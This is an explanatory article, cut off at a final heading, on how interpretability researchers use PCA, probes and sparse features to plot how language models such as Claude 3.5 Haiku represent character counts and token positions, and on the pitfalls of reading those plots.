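# Plotting how language models represent counts and positions: PCA, curve fitting and what the pictures show

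## What it means to plot a count inside a language model

Language models keep track of quantities that their input does not state, such as the number of characters on the current line or the depth of a nested bracket. Since 2023, researchers have used plots to study how they do this. They collect the vectors of numbers, called hidden vectors, that a model computes while it processes text. They then average these vectors for each value of the quantity and reduce the averages to two or three dimensions with a statistical technique called principal component analysis (PCA). The points often lie along a loop, a helix or a more contorted curve. Interpreting such a curve requires some understanding of hidden vectors, PCA, and the different things people mean when they say that a model "represents" a count.

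### Counting characters without letters

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. Software replaces each token with an integer from a fixed vocabulary before the model runs, so the model's input contains no letters. This hardly matters for many tasks, but it matters for text of fixed width, such as email archives, source code or scanned court rulings, because whether the next token should be a line break depends on how full the line is.

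In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied this task in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one of their prompts, a passage about chemical elements wraps at 50 characters, and its unfinished last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", is 42 characters long. The obvious next word is "aluminum", but with its leading space it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the right prediction is a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits with four characters to spare.

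Nobody tells the model that the limit is 50, either. Each earlier line break only bounds the limit, by showing that the word before it fitted and the word after it would not have. To predict well, the model needs an internal estimate of what Gurnee and colleagues call the line character count, which is the number of characters since the last line break, including those of the current token. A count variable is any quantity studied in this way.

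The estimate has to be stored somewhere in the model's vectors. At each layer, a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, holds a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token. This vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. The layer takes the hidden state as input, computes something, and adds the result back instead of overwriting it. The running sum across layers is called the residual stream. If an early layer computes that the line holds 42 characters, later layers can use that count only because the residual stream carries it.

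The architecture supplies token positions but not character counts. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a table of 1,024 learned vectors, one for each position in the prompt, and adds each vector to the token at that position. Other models, such as Mistral 7B, instead rotate vectors by an amount that depends on position when they compare tokens. Character counts are harder to get because five tokens may cover eight characters or forty, and the count restarts at each line break. The model must therefore learn how long each token is and add up the lengths.

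### How PCA makes the picture

A vector with thousands of entries can't be plotted directly. PCA picks a few directions in which the data vary most and keeps only the coordinates along those. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, trace the method to Pearson and Hotelling, who developed it long before computers made it practical for large datasets. The four points (10, 9), (2, 1), (7, 4) and (5, 6) are enough to show the whole procedure.

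Start by centring the data. The mean of the four points is (6, 5), and subtracting it leaves (4, 4), (−4, −4), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Next, form the covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries are the average squared value of each coordinate, and its off-diagonal entries are the average product of the two:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 8.5 & 7.5 \\ 7.5 & 8.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

(Statistical software usually divides by one less than the number of points. That rescales the matrix and changes nothing below except the size of the variances.)

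The variance of the data along a unit vector $a$ is $a^{\top} S a$. Maximising this over all unit vectors leads to the equation $Sa = \lambda a$. The best direction is therefore an eigenvector of the covariance matrix $S$, a vector that the matrix stretches without turning, and the variance along it is the stretching factor $\lambda$, the eigenvalue. Here the leading eigenvector points along the diagonal, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalue 16. The other is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalue 1. These are the first and second principal components, PC1 and PC2. With more dimensions, each new component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all earlier ones.

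The last step is projection. Multiplying each centred point by PC1 gives its coordinate on the new axis: 5.66, −5.66, 0 and 0.

PC1 holds 16 of the 17 units of variance, so it "explains 94% of the variance". No other straight line has a smaller sum of squared distances to the four points. But the projection onto PC1 puts (7, 4) and (5, 6) on the same spot, because they differ only along the direction that holds the remaining 6%, which the projection discards.

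The percentage of variance explained measures spread, and treating spread as importance is an assumption. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, calls it strong and sometimes incorrect. Jolliffe and Cadima give an example with nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth. PC1 explains 78.8% of the variance and amounts to tooth size. PC2 explains only 16.7%, but it is the component that separates two groups of teeth that probably come from different animals.

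The mismatch can be worse in neural networks. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to output two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It computed both correctly on inputs it had not seen in training, and the two played the same role in its output. Yet the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the top components showed clear clusters for the easy property and almost no structure for the hard one, so a researcher with only that plot would have missed that the network computes the hard property.

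The percentage of variance explained also depends on the data PCA is applied to. Gurnee and colleagues report that six components capture 95% of the variance in 150 means, one for each count from 1 to 150. Each mean is the average hidden state over all tokens that share a count. The 95% therefore leaves out most of the variation among individual tokens, which the averaging removed. "Explained" also has no causal sense here, because PCA does not test whether the model uses the directions it finds.

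The sign of each principal component is arbitrary, so a curve and its mirror image represent the same result. The axes also depend on the data used to compute them, so two plots of different subsets do not share a coordinate system, even when both have an axis labeled "PC1".

### Directions, superposition and probes

Much of the work on hidden states starts from the idea that a model stores each property of the text, or feature, as a direction. If a feature is present, the hidden state has a component along its direction, and a longer component means the feature is more strongly present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave this idea its standard form and addressed the problem that a model seems to need far more features than its vectors have dimensions.

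A network can represent more features than it has dimensions through superposition, in which features share one space along directions that are almost at right angles. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Because the directions aren't exactly perpendicular, the features interfere, and each active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference does little harm when features are rarely active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest, much as PCA would. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

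Two common tools for finding features are the sparse autoencoder and the linear probe. A sparse autoencoder learns more directions than the hidden state has dimensions, and rebuilds each hidden state as a weighted sum of only a few of them. These directions are called sparse features. Using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, Gurnee and colleagues found one feature active on the word "called" in the aluminum prompt that responds to counts of roughly 35 to 55, and another that responds to counts of roughly 45 to 65. To train a linear probe, researchers take many hidden states labeled with their counts and fit a linear function, a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant, to predict the count. They usually score the probe by R², the share of the variation in the count that the prediction accounts for, which is 1 for a perfect fit.

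A linear probe predicts character count very well in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an R² of 0.985 after layer 1. Gurnee and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the model stores the count along a straight line, with 10 near one end and 140 near the other.

### The bent wire

A straight wire with evenly spaced marks from 0 to 150 lies along a single direction. If it is bent into a half circle, it lies in a plane, and if it is wound into a coil, it takes up three dimensions. One number is enough to give a position along the wire in all three shapes. The wire's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to give a position along it, which stays at one. Its embedding dimension is the number of dimensions of the space it bends through, which rises from one to three.

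PCA shows only the embedding dimension. For the half circle, PC1 runs parallel to the diameter and explains 84% of the variance, and PC2 explains the other 16%. Counting components would therefore suggest two quantities when there is only one. Shlens makes the same point with a rider on a Ferris wheel. One angle completely describes the rider's position, but PCA cannot recover that angle as a component.

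The best linear probe for predicting the mark from its two coordinates on the half circle has an R² of about 0.985, the same to three decimals as the probe in Claude. The match is a coincidence and does not mean that the model's curve is a half circle. But it shows that we cannot use a score this high to distinguish a straight line from a wire whose two ends point in opposite directions.

Placing counts along a curve has advantages over placing them on a straight line. Hidden states are noisy, so the vectors for neighbouring counts need some minimum gap between them. If 150 counts lie on a straight ray from the origin, that gap makes the vectors for high counts far longer than those for low ones. Transformers handle such differences in length poorly because they rescale their vectors at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues argue that vectors on a curve can have similar lengths and still be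 far enough apart.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, add a reason based on what later layers can do. Those layers take in the hidden state through linear functions, and along a straight wire every linear function of the position only climbs or falls. On the half circle, height above the diameter is also a linear function, and it peaks at mark 75, so a later layer can respond to "about halfway" in one step. More bends in more dimensions make more such functions available, but why the bends tend to look like waves needs a separate explanation.

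A curve or surface of this kind, along which a represented quantity changes, is called a feature manifold. According to Modell and colleagues, if nearby values get nearby vectors and no two values share a vector, a quantity that runs over an interval becomes a curve with two ends, and a cyclic quantity such as the time of year becomes a closed loop, however much either is stretched or folded. Nobody has shown that real hidden states meet the strict mathematical definition of a manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) say in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope". In practice, they use it to mean a curved, low-dimensional structure on which the vectors appear to lie.

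### From GPT-2's helix to multidimensional features

An early picture of such a curve came from GPT-2's position vectors, which are parameters of the model and so can be plotted without running any text or averaging. Yedidia (2023) plotted them using PCA in the blog post *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*. The vectors formed a helix, with the first positions at one end and the last at the other. Three components explained about 90% of the variance in the smallest OpenAI version. Yedidia reasoned that a human engineer might instead reserve one of each vector's 768 entries for position and write 0, 1, 2 and so on into it, which would put all the vectors on a straight line.

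Others had already noticed two patterns that a helix explains. Single entries of the vectors trace roughly a sine wave across positions, and the similarity between the vectors for two positions rises and falls periodically with the distance between them.

Yedidia left position 0 out of the plots because it was an extreme outlier, and the last position was also odd. Eight of the nine GPT-2 models (four from OpenAI and five from Stanford) showed a clear helix, while the largest OpenAI model showed something only faintly similar. Leaving out the first 100 positions made the OpenAI helices neater and raised the share of variance that three components explain. Plotting only those 100 positions produced a different shape because PCA computed new axes, although the vectors themselves had not changed.

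A helix in a lookup table reveals little about how a model represents quantities that it works out from text. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied what models compute from text. Using sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles, in calendar order. They call a feature truly multidimensional only if no rotation of the space splits it into two statistically independent parts, as might happen with latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, as with breeds of dog.

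In response to their work, Chris Olah clarified in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the older claim that features are directions had conflated two ideas, that a feature is one-dimensional and that features combine by simple addition. Olah considers the second idea much deeper, and a curved feature can satisfy it. He also cautioned that when a manifold looks clean in its first few components, the remaining components may be essential to its geometry rather than noise. Modell and colleagues soon found an example in Mistral 7B, where the circles of days and months look flat in a two-dimensional plot but rise and fall along the third component.

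### Four claims that a picture may serve

People have used PCA plots of counts to support four increasingly strong claims, each of which requires different evidence: that the count can be decoded, that the mean activations for each count lie on a curve, that the curve is continuous, and that the model uses it.

A count is decodable if some function, usually a linear probe, recovers it from hidden states that were not used to fit the function. Testing on new hidden states matters because a probe can do much better on the tokens it was trained on. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) trained probes for bracket depth in three open models and got at least 99% right on the training tokens but only 53 to 57% on new ones, where guessing would give about 9%. Decodability also doesn't require a curve. In the same models, a probe could partly recover the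 size of a number in the text, with a best R² on new tokens between 0.54 and 0.69, though the means for successive sizes followed no clear order in the PCA plot.

The plot shows most directly that the means lie on a curve. Bassi and Tomar point out that individual tokens can still scatter widely around a neat line of means, or fall into several clumps with the mean in the empty space between them.

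Continuity is harder to show, because character counts are whole numbers. The plot has 150 dots, and the plotting software draws the line that joins them. Olah suggests checking whether an intermediate concept has an intermediate position, for instance whether "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday. The model might instead have a handful of separate features that overlap, which can look much the same on a plot. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) describes PCA on small groups of sparse features, using only how strongly each feature was active and not its direction. Curved shapes still appeared, purely from the way the activations rose and fell together.

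A plot of hidden states can't show whether the model uses the curve, because that is a question about cause and effect. Lampinen and colleagues adopt a sensible working rule from neuroscience, under which a pattern counts as a representation if the information can be reliably decoded from it and if changing the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. A pattern can meet the first condition but not the second. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found a U-shaped arrangement of the numbers from 0 to 100 in a language model and then found that the shape was not causal. Bassi and Tomar swapped the part of a hidden state that lies in the top three components for the same part from a token with a different count, and their probes' accuracy fell sharply. This shows where the information is but not whether the model uses it, because, as they acknowledge, they did not test the text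 the model goes on to write.

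## Collecting hidden states and averaging them by count

Each dot in a plot of counts is an average of hidden states, and its position depends on which tokens are included. To compute these averages, a researcher defines the count, prepares text that covers its values, runs the model, saves the hidden state of every suitable token at one layer, and averages the saved vectors that share a count to get a per-count mean. Early choices in this procedure, made before running PCA, can create a curve in the plot or prevent one from appearing.

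### Defining the count

The count of 42 for "called" in the aluminum prompt includes the word itself. Counting only the characters before it would give 35, because "called" and its leading space take up seven characters. The two conventions differ by the length of the token, which varies, so switching between them changes which hidden states are averaged together.

A model may not track a quantity even when we define it precisely. Gurnee and colleagues report that they first tried to understand line breaking with probes and patching (replacing part of a hidden state with values from another input) and made little progress. They were probing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a fusion of token position and line width. They did not yet know to distinguish the line's width from its character count, and they did not expect the model to store the width only on line-break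 tokens. They eventually identified the right quantities using sparse features. Even then, they saw dozens of features vaguely related to line breaks, and the roles of these features became clear only on synthetic text.

As a safeguard, the researcher can group the same hidden states by several candidate quantities, such as characters since the line break, tokens since the line break and characters remaining. The researcher can then compare how well each set of group means predicts hidden states from new documents.

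### Building the text

Gurnee and colleagues stripped the line breaks from varied prose and inserted new ones at the last word boundary that kept each line within a fixed width. They used 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. Because software places the breaks, it can also label every token with its exact count.

Rewrapping a text moves the same words to different character counts. For example, if we wrap the opening of the Gettysburg Address at 40 characters, the word "conceived" ends at character 23 of the third line. If we wrap it at 60, the word ends at character 39 of the second line. The words before it are the same, so any difference between the two hidden states must come from the line breaks.

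Using several widths also helps to separate the count from the number of characters remaining, which is the width minus the count. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), a replication on openly available models, uses 1,000 web documents, all wrapped at width 150. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tests line breaking at widths up to 300 but also fits its probes only at width 150. At that width, a count of 100 always means 50 characters remaining, so a curve ordered by one quantity is also ordered by the other. T-Tech found that the means for its stronger models complete a turn about every 155 characters, close to the wrap width. With text of only one width, we can't tell whether that turn depends on the count or on the fraction of the line already used.

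### Choosing tokens and a layer

The first line of a prompt is a poor source of hidden states because the text so far does not show the line width, and the count tracks the position in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks reliably by the third line. Line-break tokens need separate treatment because they carry the width of the line that has just ended. Some tokenizers merge a break with spaces or other characters, so T-Tech classes any token whose text contains a line break as a line-break token. The first token of the prompt should also be excluded. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) drops it because it attracts much of the model's attention and distorts the plots.

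Researchers usually choose a layer by fitting a linear probe at each one and taking the layer where the probe scores best. Todd and colleagues chose layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, where their probe reached an R² of 0.86. The best layer ranged from 3 to 18 across T-Tech's seven models, so a layer that works well for one model may not work well for another. It is safer to choose the layer using one set of documents and make the plot from another.

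Sampling needs care because every line passes through the low counts, while only wide documents reach the high ones. A count of 10 occurs at all 28 widths, a count of 100 at eleven, and a count of 148 at only one. Drawing the same number of tokens for each count makes the means about equally precise, but the mix of widths still differs between counts.

### Separating the count from what travels with it

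The changing mix of widths can bend the curve. If hidden states also carry information about width, the means will drift as narrow documents drop out, even if nothing else changes. This could happen in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where Gurnee and colleagues show three sparse features that are active between roughly 20 and 45 characters. One responds at every width, another responds more strongly on wide lines, and the third responds more strongly near the end of the line. A researcher can remove the drift by keeping only widths from 100 to 150 and counts up to 80, then sampling equally from every combination of width and count. They can also check for drift by plotting a separate curve for each width on the same axes.

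Averaging by token position avoids this difficulty. Song and Zhong write the hidden state at position $t$ of text $s$ as a sum of four parts:

$$h_{s,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_s + \mathrm{resid}_{s,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average deviation at that position, $\mathrm{ctx}_s$ is the average deviation in that text, and the residual is what remains. Every text supplies one token at every position, so averaging by position cancels differences between texts. Averaging by count may not cancel them, because narrow documents have no high counts.

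Their results also show why position is a confound. The position parts trace a smooth curve, often a spiral, in several models. On the same web text, the size of the position part relative to the whole averaged 0.84 across the layers of GPT-2 but only 0.14 in Llama 2. This is a ratio of operator norms, which compares the two sets of vectors along the strongest direction of each, and not a share of variance. If the count rises with position in the prompt, a plot of counts may only show the position curve. Taking lines from many places in each document removes that correlation.

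Within a line, the character count still rises with the number of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which move information between tokens, rely on this. The heads start from the number of tokens times an average length of about four characters, then correct for longer or shorter tokens. To tell the two quantities apart, a researcher can compare tokens at the same position in their lines. Among tokens that come tenth, for example, those with character counts near 50 should lie further along the curve than those near 35.

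Word choice also varies with the count. Only a one-character token at the start of a line, such as "I" or an opening quotation mark, can have a count of 1. Long words are more common at the start of a line because the first word is one that did not fit on the line before. Brackets are even more closely tied to the count, in their case nesting depth, and Bassi and Tomar suspect that their depth probes learned to recognise particular bracket characters.

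One check is to compare the same word at different counts, as with "conceived". Another is to use text whose content carries no information about position. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, used randomly generated strings of 5 to 49 characters. Song and Zhong gave the model BLOOM random tokens and still found a similar position curve, so word order in natural text can't produce the curve. However, a model may process random text differently from prose.

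### What to feed to PCA

PCA accepts any collection of vectors, and researchers have used it on several kinds. Each gives the percentage of variance explained a different meaning.

| Input | One point is | 100% of the variance covers |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden states | one token | every difference among tokens, including topic and wording |
| Per-count means | the average of all tokens with one count | differences between counts, plus sampling noise |
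| Probe weights | the weights a probe uses to recognise one count | differences among those weights |
| Sparse-feature directions | one feature | differences among the selected features |

PCA run on all the hidden states may miss the count altogether. The neuroscience paper *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) explains that PCA ignores the conditions of an experiment when it minimises error. The paper's alternative also compresses the raw data, but it tries to reconstruct the average for each condition. A simpler way to include the count is to average the hidden states for each count before running PCA.

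A probe's weights depend on the noise in the hidden states as well as the signal, so they are not equivalent to means, even though they look like a close substitute. Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe to sort hidden states into 150 counts, which gave them one weight vector per count. Six principal components hold 82% of the variance of those vectors, against 95% for the means. Because of the probe's dependence on noise, this gap does not show that the means are a cleaner version of the same thing.

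A two-dimensional example makes this clear. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state is the count signal plus noise, and the second entry is the same noise alone. The means move only along the first entry. But the best probe subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights are (1, −1), and half of the probe's direction has nothing to do with where the means go. A method by Haufe and colleagues, which *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* describes for brain signals, corrects for this by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. If the signal has variance 4 and the noise has variance 9, the product is

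$$\begin{pmatrix} 13 & 9 \\ 9 & 9 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which points along the first entry, as the means do.

Sparse-feature directions have a different problem, selection. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each feature's activity at each count and found ten features whose activity varied strongly and smoothly. Features picked this way are likely to look orderly. Ten points also span at most nine dimensions once centred, so a few components will hold a large share of their variance almost regardless of what the model does.

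### Between-count and within-count variance

The variance of all hidden states splits exactly into two parts. Let $h_i$ be one of $N$ hidden states, $m_v$ the mean of the $n_v$ states with count $v$, and $m$ the overall mean. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert h_i - m\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_v n_v \lVert m_v - m\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_v \sum_{i \in v} \lVert h_i - m_v\rVert^2$$

The first term on the right is the between-count variance, which PCA on the means describes. The second is the within-count variance, which averaging removes.

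In an invented example, the between-count variance is 4 and the within-count variance is 96. A typical mean lies about 2 units from the centre of the data (the square root of 4), while a typical token lies nearly 10 units from its own mean. If six principal components capture 95% of the variance of the means, they show 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 of between-count variance, which is 3.8% of the total variance of 100. Usually only the 95% figure appears beside the plot.

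With a share of 3.8%, the curve can still be easy to see among individual tokens, depending on where the within-count variance lies. If that variance were spread evenly over the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, only about 0.14 units of it would fall in those six directions, and the tokens would lie close to the curve. If most of it fell in those six directions, the scatter of the tokens would hide the curve. Plotting individual tokens on the axes computed from the means can distinguish these cases, which the percentages alone can't do.

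The within-count variance also determines how many tokens each mean needs. A mean over *n* independent tokens has sampling noise with variance 96/*n*. With 1,000 tokens per count, this is about 0.1, which is small compared with the signal of 4, but with 20 tokens it is 4.8, which is larger than the signal.

Tokens from the same document are not independent, so averaging 1,000 of them may reduce noise only as much as averaging far fewer independent tokens. Suppose half of the within-count variance comes from differences between documents, and the 1,000 tokens come equally from 20 documents. The noise is then 48/20 + 48/1,000, or about 2.4, which is more than half the signal. Neighbouring counts often come from the same lines, so their means tend to share errors, which can look like a smooth drift. A simple test is to compute the means separately from two halves of the documents and project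 both sets onto axes computed from one half. Structure that comes only from sampling noise should not match across the halves.

### What an average can hide

Averaging more tokens reduces sampling noise, but the mean may still be unlike any individual hidden state. Suppose a model has no graded count, only two clusters of hidden states, one for "early in the line" and one for "late in the line". Between counts of 30 and 50, the share of tokens in the late cluster rises steadily from 0 to 100%. The means then move in even steps from the early cluster to the late one, and the mean for 40 falls halfway between them, where there are no tokens. On the plot, this switch looks like a gradual scale. The spread within each count reveals the switch, because it is largest at 40 and shrinks towards 30 and 50. A histogram of individual tokens along the axis between the clusters would also show two peaks.

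Averaging can also flatten a real curve. Gurnee and colleagues' 150-way probe has a typical error of 5 characters, so individual hidden states separate neighbouring counts much less cleanly than the plotted averages do. Suppose this error arises because hidden states with the same count are scattered along the curve in a normal distribution. Where the curve bends, their average falls inside the bend. This shrinks the radius of a circular component by about 2% if it completes one turn every 150 characters, and by about 42% if it completes one every 30. The averages would therefore understate fine ripples much more than broad bends.

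In Llama-3.1-8B, Todd and colleagues found that three principal components capture 96.8% of the variance of the per-count means, which follow a helix-like path. When they fitted an ideal helix to all the tokens with counts from 20 to 150, it captured 69% of the variance. The 69% reflects both the spread of tokens around their means and any mismatch between the means and the ideal helix.

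## Reading the projection: the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues applied PCA to the 150 per-count means from layer 2 of Claude 3.5 Haiku and drew the top six components as two three-dimensional plots. The points follow a path like a helix in PCs 1 to 3 and a more complicated twist in PCs 4 to 6.

Both plots show the same 150 points. The first plot shows three of each point's six coordinates and the second shows the other three, so two stretches of the curve that cross in one plot may be far apart in the other. The apparent size of the second twist can also be misleading, because plotting software usually scales each plot to fill its frame. PCs 4 to 6 each hold no more variance than any of PCs 1 to 3.

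The plots settle what the linear probe's high score left open. If the means lay on a straight line, PC1 would hold all of their variance apart from sampling noise. Instead the variance spreads over several components, and the top six together hold 95%. (In Llama-3.1-8B, T-Tech found 97.1% in the first three alone.)

### Ten features along the curve

Sparse features can mark places along the curve, whereas PCA only gives axes for the whole of it. Gurnee and colleagues took their features from a dictionary of 10 million, which they learned with a crosscoder. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced this variant of the sparse autoencoder for features that span several layers.

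Gurnee and colleagues picked out ten features for their smooth response to the count, and together these features cover the whole range. Each is active over one stretch of counts, and the stretches overlap so that two features are active for most counts. Researchers call this arrangement tiling. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

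Ten features can describe 150 counts because the relative activities of two neighbouring features indicate a position between them. Each feature contributes its direction multiplied by its activity. Suppose two neighbouring features have directions of length 1 at right angles. If their activities are $1-t$ and $t$, their sum moves along a straight line from one direction to the other, and its length drops to 0.71 halfway. If the activities are $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, the sum keeps its length and traces a quarter circle. The activities in Claude 3.5 Haiku look like these cosine and sine waves, so the features should rebuild a curve rather than a zigzag.

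To check how well the ten features capture the curve, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt each hidden state from those features alone, averaged the results by count and projected the averages onto the same six components. The rebuilt curve stays close to the original, with mild kinks near the feature directions.

The features for high counts are also wider than those for low counts, meaning that they are active over longer stretches. People and animals similarly distinguish large numbers less finely than small ones. Part of the widening could come from averaging. If the model's estimate of the count is less accurate on long lines, a feature tuned to that estimate will look wider when we plot it against the true count. For example, a feature with a width (standard deviation) of 8 characters would appear to have a width of 8.5 where the model's error is 3, and 11.3 where the error is 8. But this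 blurring would not move the peaks further apart. If about two features are active at most counts, the wider features must also be spaced further apart, so the widening is probably real.

The number ten may also depend on the size of the dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small sparse autoencoders on points from a circle. As they allowed more features, each one covered a shorter arc, and the training loss kept improving slightly up to dozens of features. In the worst case they simulated, a dictionary with room for 100 million features found only 3 million distinct ones, because most of the remaining room went to a single curve. The problem went away in their toy data when the points also varied in distance from the centre, but they don't know which case real models resemble.

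Gurnee and colleagues compared three dictionaries of different sizes and found features with very similar, gradually widening ranges in each. They suggest that the start of the line, where the count is at its minimum, fixes the position of the first feature and therefore of the others. Some feature splitting does occur, as with the three features that respond differently to line width.

Bhalla and colleagues found a less tidy arrangement in Llama-3.1-8B's curves for concepts such as years, temperatures and colours. A dictionary could describe a curve with a small fixed group of features that are all active along its whole length, or with separate features that each cover one piece. The dictionaries they trained mixed the two, with many partly redundant features for each curve. Some features for years tracked the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others tracked the decade.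 Bhalla and colleagues studied different concepts from character counts, at a much later layer, but part of the contrast may come from how Gurnee and colleagues selected their ten features.

### Reading the similarity matrix

The 150-way probe consists of one logistic probe per count, which together turn a hidden state into a probability for each count. We can also estimate the count for a single token by projecting its hidden state onto the six components and taking the nearest point on the curve. Gurnee and colleagues treat the length of the projected vector as a measure of the model's confidence.

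Plotting each probe's average response against the true count gives a square heat map with a bright diagonal, because each probe responds most to its own count. The diagonal widens towards high counts, as the features do. Two fainter bands lie on each side of it, where a probe's response rises slightly again after falling. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing.

The same pattern appears in the cosine similarities between the per-count means. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Each row of the similarity matrix compares one count with all the others. Similarity is high for neighbouring counts, negative for counts further away, and positive again beyond those. The probe weights and the feature directions also show this pattern.

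It helps to know what simpler shapes would look like in such a matrix. If the means lay on a straight line through their centre, every entry would be 1 or −1, and the matrix would consist of four solid blocks. On a circle, similarity would fall smoothly to −1 at the opposite point and then rise. The matrix for Claude 3.5 Haiku matches neither. In the three-dimensional plot, the negative band corresponds to counts on the far side of the centre, and the outer positive band corresponds to a stretch where the curve bends back towards the direction it started from. (Squeezing many distinct values into a few dimensions is enough to produce such bands.)

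The matrix is a useful check on the plot because it uses every dimension. Suppose that two counts both have coordinates (2, 0, 0) on PCs 1 to 3, but one has 1.5 on PC4 and the other has −1.5. The plot of the first three components shows them as a single dot. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{2 \times 2 - 1.5 \times 1.5}{2^2 + 1.5^2} = \frac{1.75}{6.25} = 0.28$$

so the matrix shows that they are well apart.

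Cosine similarity ignores length, so the matrix can't distinguish two counts that lie in the same direction at different distances from the origin. It also depends on where the origin is, so adding one large vector to every mean would push all the similarities towards 1 and hide the bands, although the curve would keep its shape. Dunefsky and colleagues avoid the second problem by subtracting the average vector before computing their similarities.

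The width of the bright diagonal indicates how finely a layer separates neighbouring counts. Gurnee and colleagues compared probes trained after layers 0, 1, 2 and 3 and found that, with each layer, the peak around each count narrowed and the outer bands strengthened.

### From token lengths to a count

To explain where the curve comes from, Gurnee and colleagues examined attention heads. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) divides a head's work into two parts with separate weights. The QK part sets how much the head attends to, or reads from, each token. It multiplies the current token's hidden state by one matrix, $W_Q$, to get a query, and the hidden state of each token it could read by another, $W_K$, to get a key. A larger dot product between query and key means more attention. The OV part sets what the head adds to the current token's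 residual stream from the tokens it reads.

The model computes the count from the length of each token, which it has learned to store in its embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before layer 0. Gurnee and colleagues grouped the embeddings by token length, from 1 to 14 characters, and found that they already form a small curve. The curve is roughly circular in PC1 and PC2 and oscillates along PC3, and these three components capture 70% of the variance.

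The paper uses a simplified example to show how an attention head could add up token lengths. At the start of a line, the head puts all its attention on the last line break. Each new token takes a fixed share $\alpha$ of that attention, so after $j$ tokens the line break keeps $1 - \alpha j$. The line break contributes nothing to the output, and every other token contributes a vector in one fixed direction whose length is proportional to the token's character count. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, a line with 35 characters gives an output of length 0.05 × 35 = 1.75, and the head can handle lines of up to 20 tokens. As the count grows, the output moves along a ray.

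Each of the real heads is informative over a different range of the line. One layer-0 head, L0H1, attends to the line break for about the first four tokens, which pushes the estimate towards counts of 5 to 20 and away from 30 to 80. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over roughly the last four to eight tokens. Once none of its attention is on the line break, its default estimate is 40, which is about right for eight tokens of five characters each. Tokens shorter than four characters move this estimate down towards 10 to 35, and tokens of five or more move it up. When its attention is split between the line break and other tokens, its output is a blend of these effects.

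Gurnee and colleagues plotted the average output of each important layer-0 head on the first three principal components of the count probes. Each head's output lies close to a ray, but the sum of the outputs is a curve. For example, if one head's output grew only over the first 20 characters and another's grew only from 20 to 60, their sum would move in the first head's direction, then turn and move in the second's.

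A single head can't easily produce such a bend. Its output is a weighted average of the vectors it reads, passed through a linear function, so most of the output's curvature has to be in those vectors already. Heads in layer 1 can read the estimate from layer 0 as well as the token lengths. Their outputs are curved, and together they make the estimate more precise. If we take as the prediction the count whose probe responds most strongly to the heads' summed output, five layer-0 heads predict the true count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from both layers reach 0.97. These scores are not directly comparable with the linear probe's 0.985, because that probe could use the whole hidden state.

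This account leaves out the MLPs, the other main component of each layer, which process each token separately. Gurnee and colleagues ignored them because attention affects the count representation four times as much. But an effect a quarter as large is not negligible, and because MLPs are nonlinear, a single MLP can bend a curve on its own.

### Rotating one curve onto another

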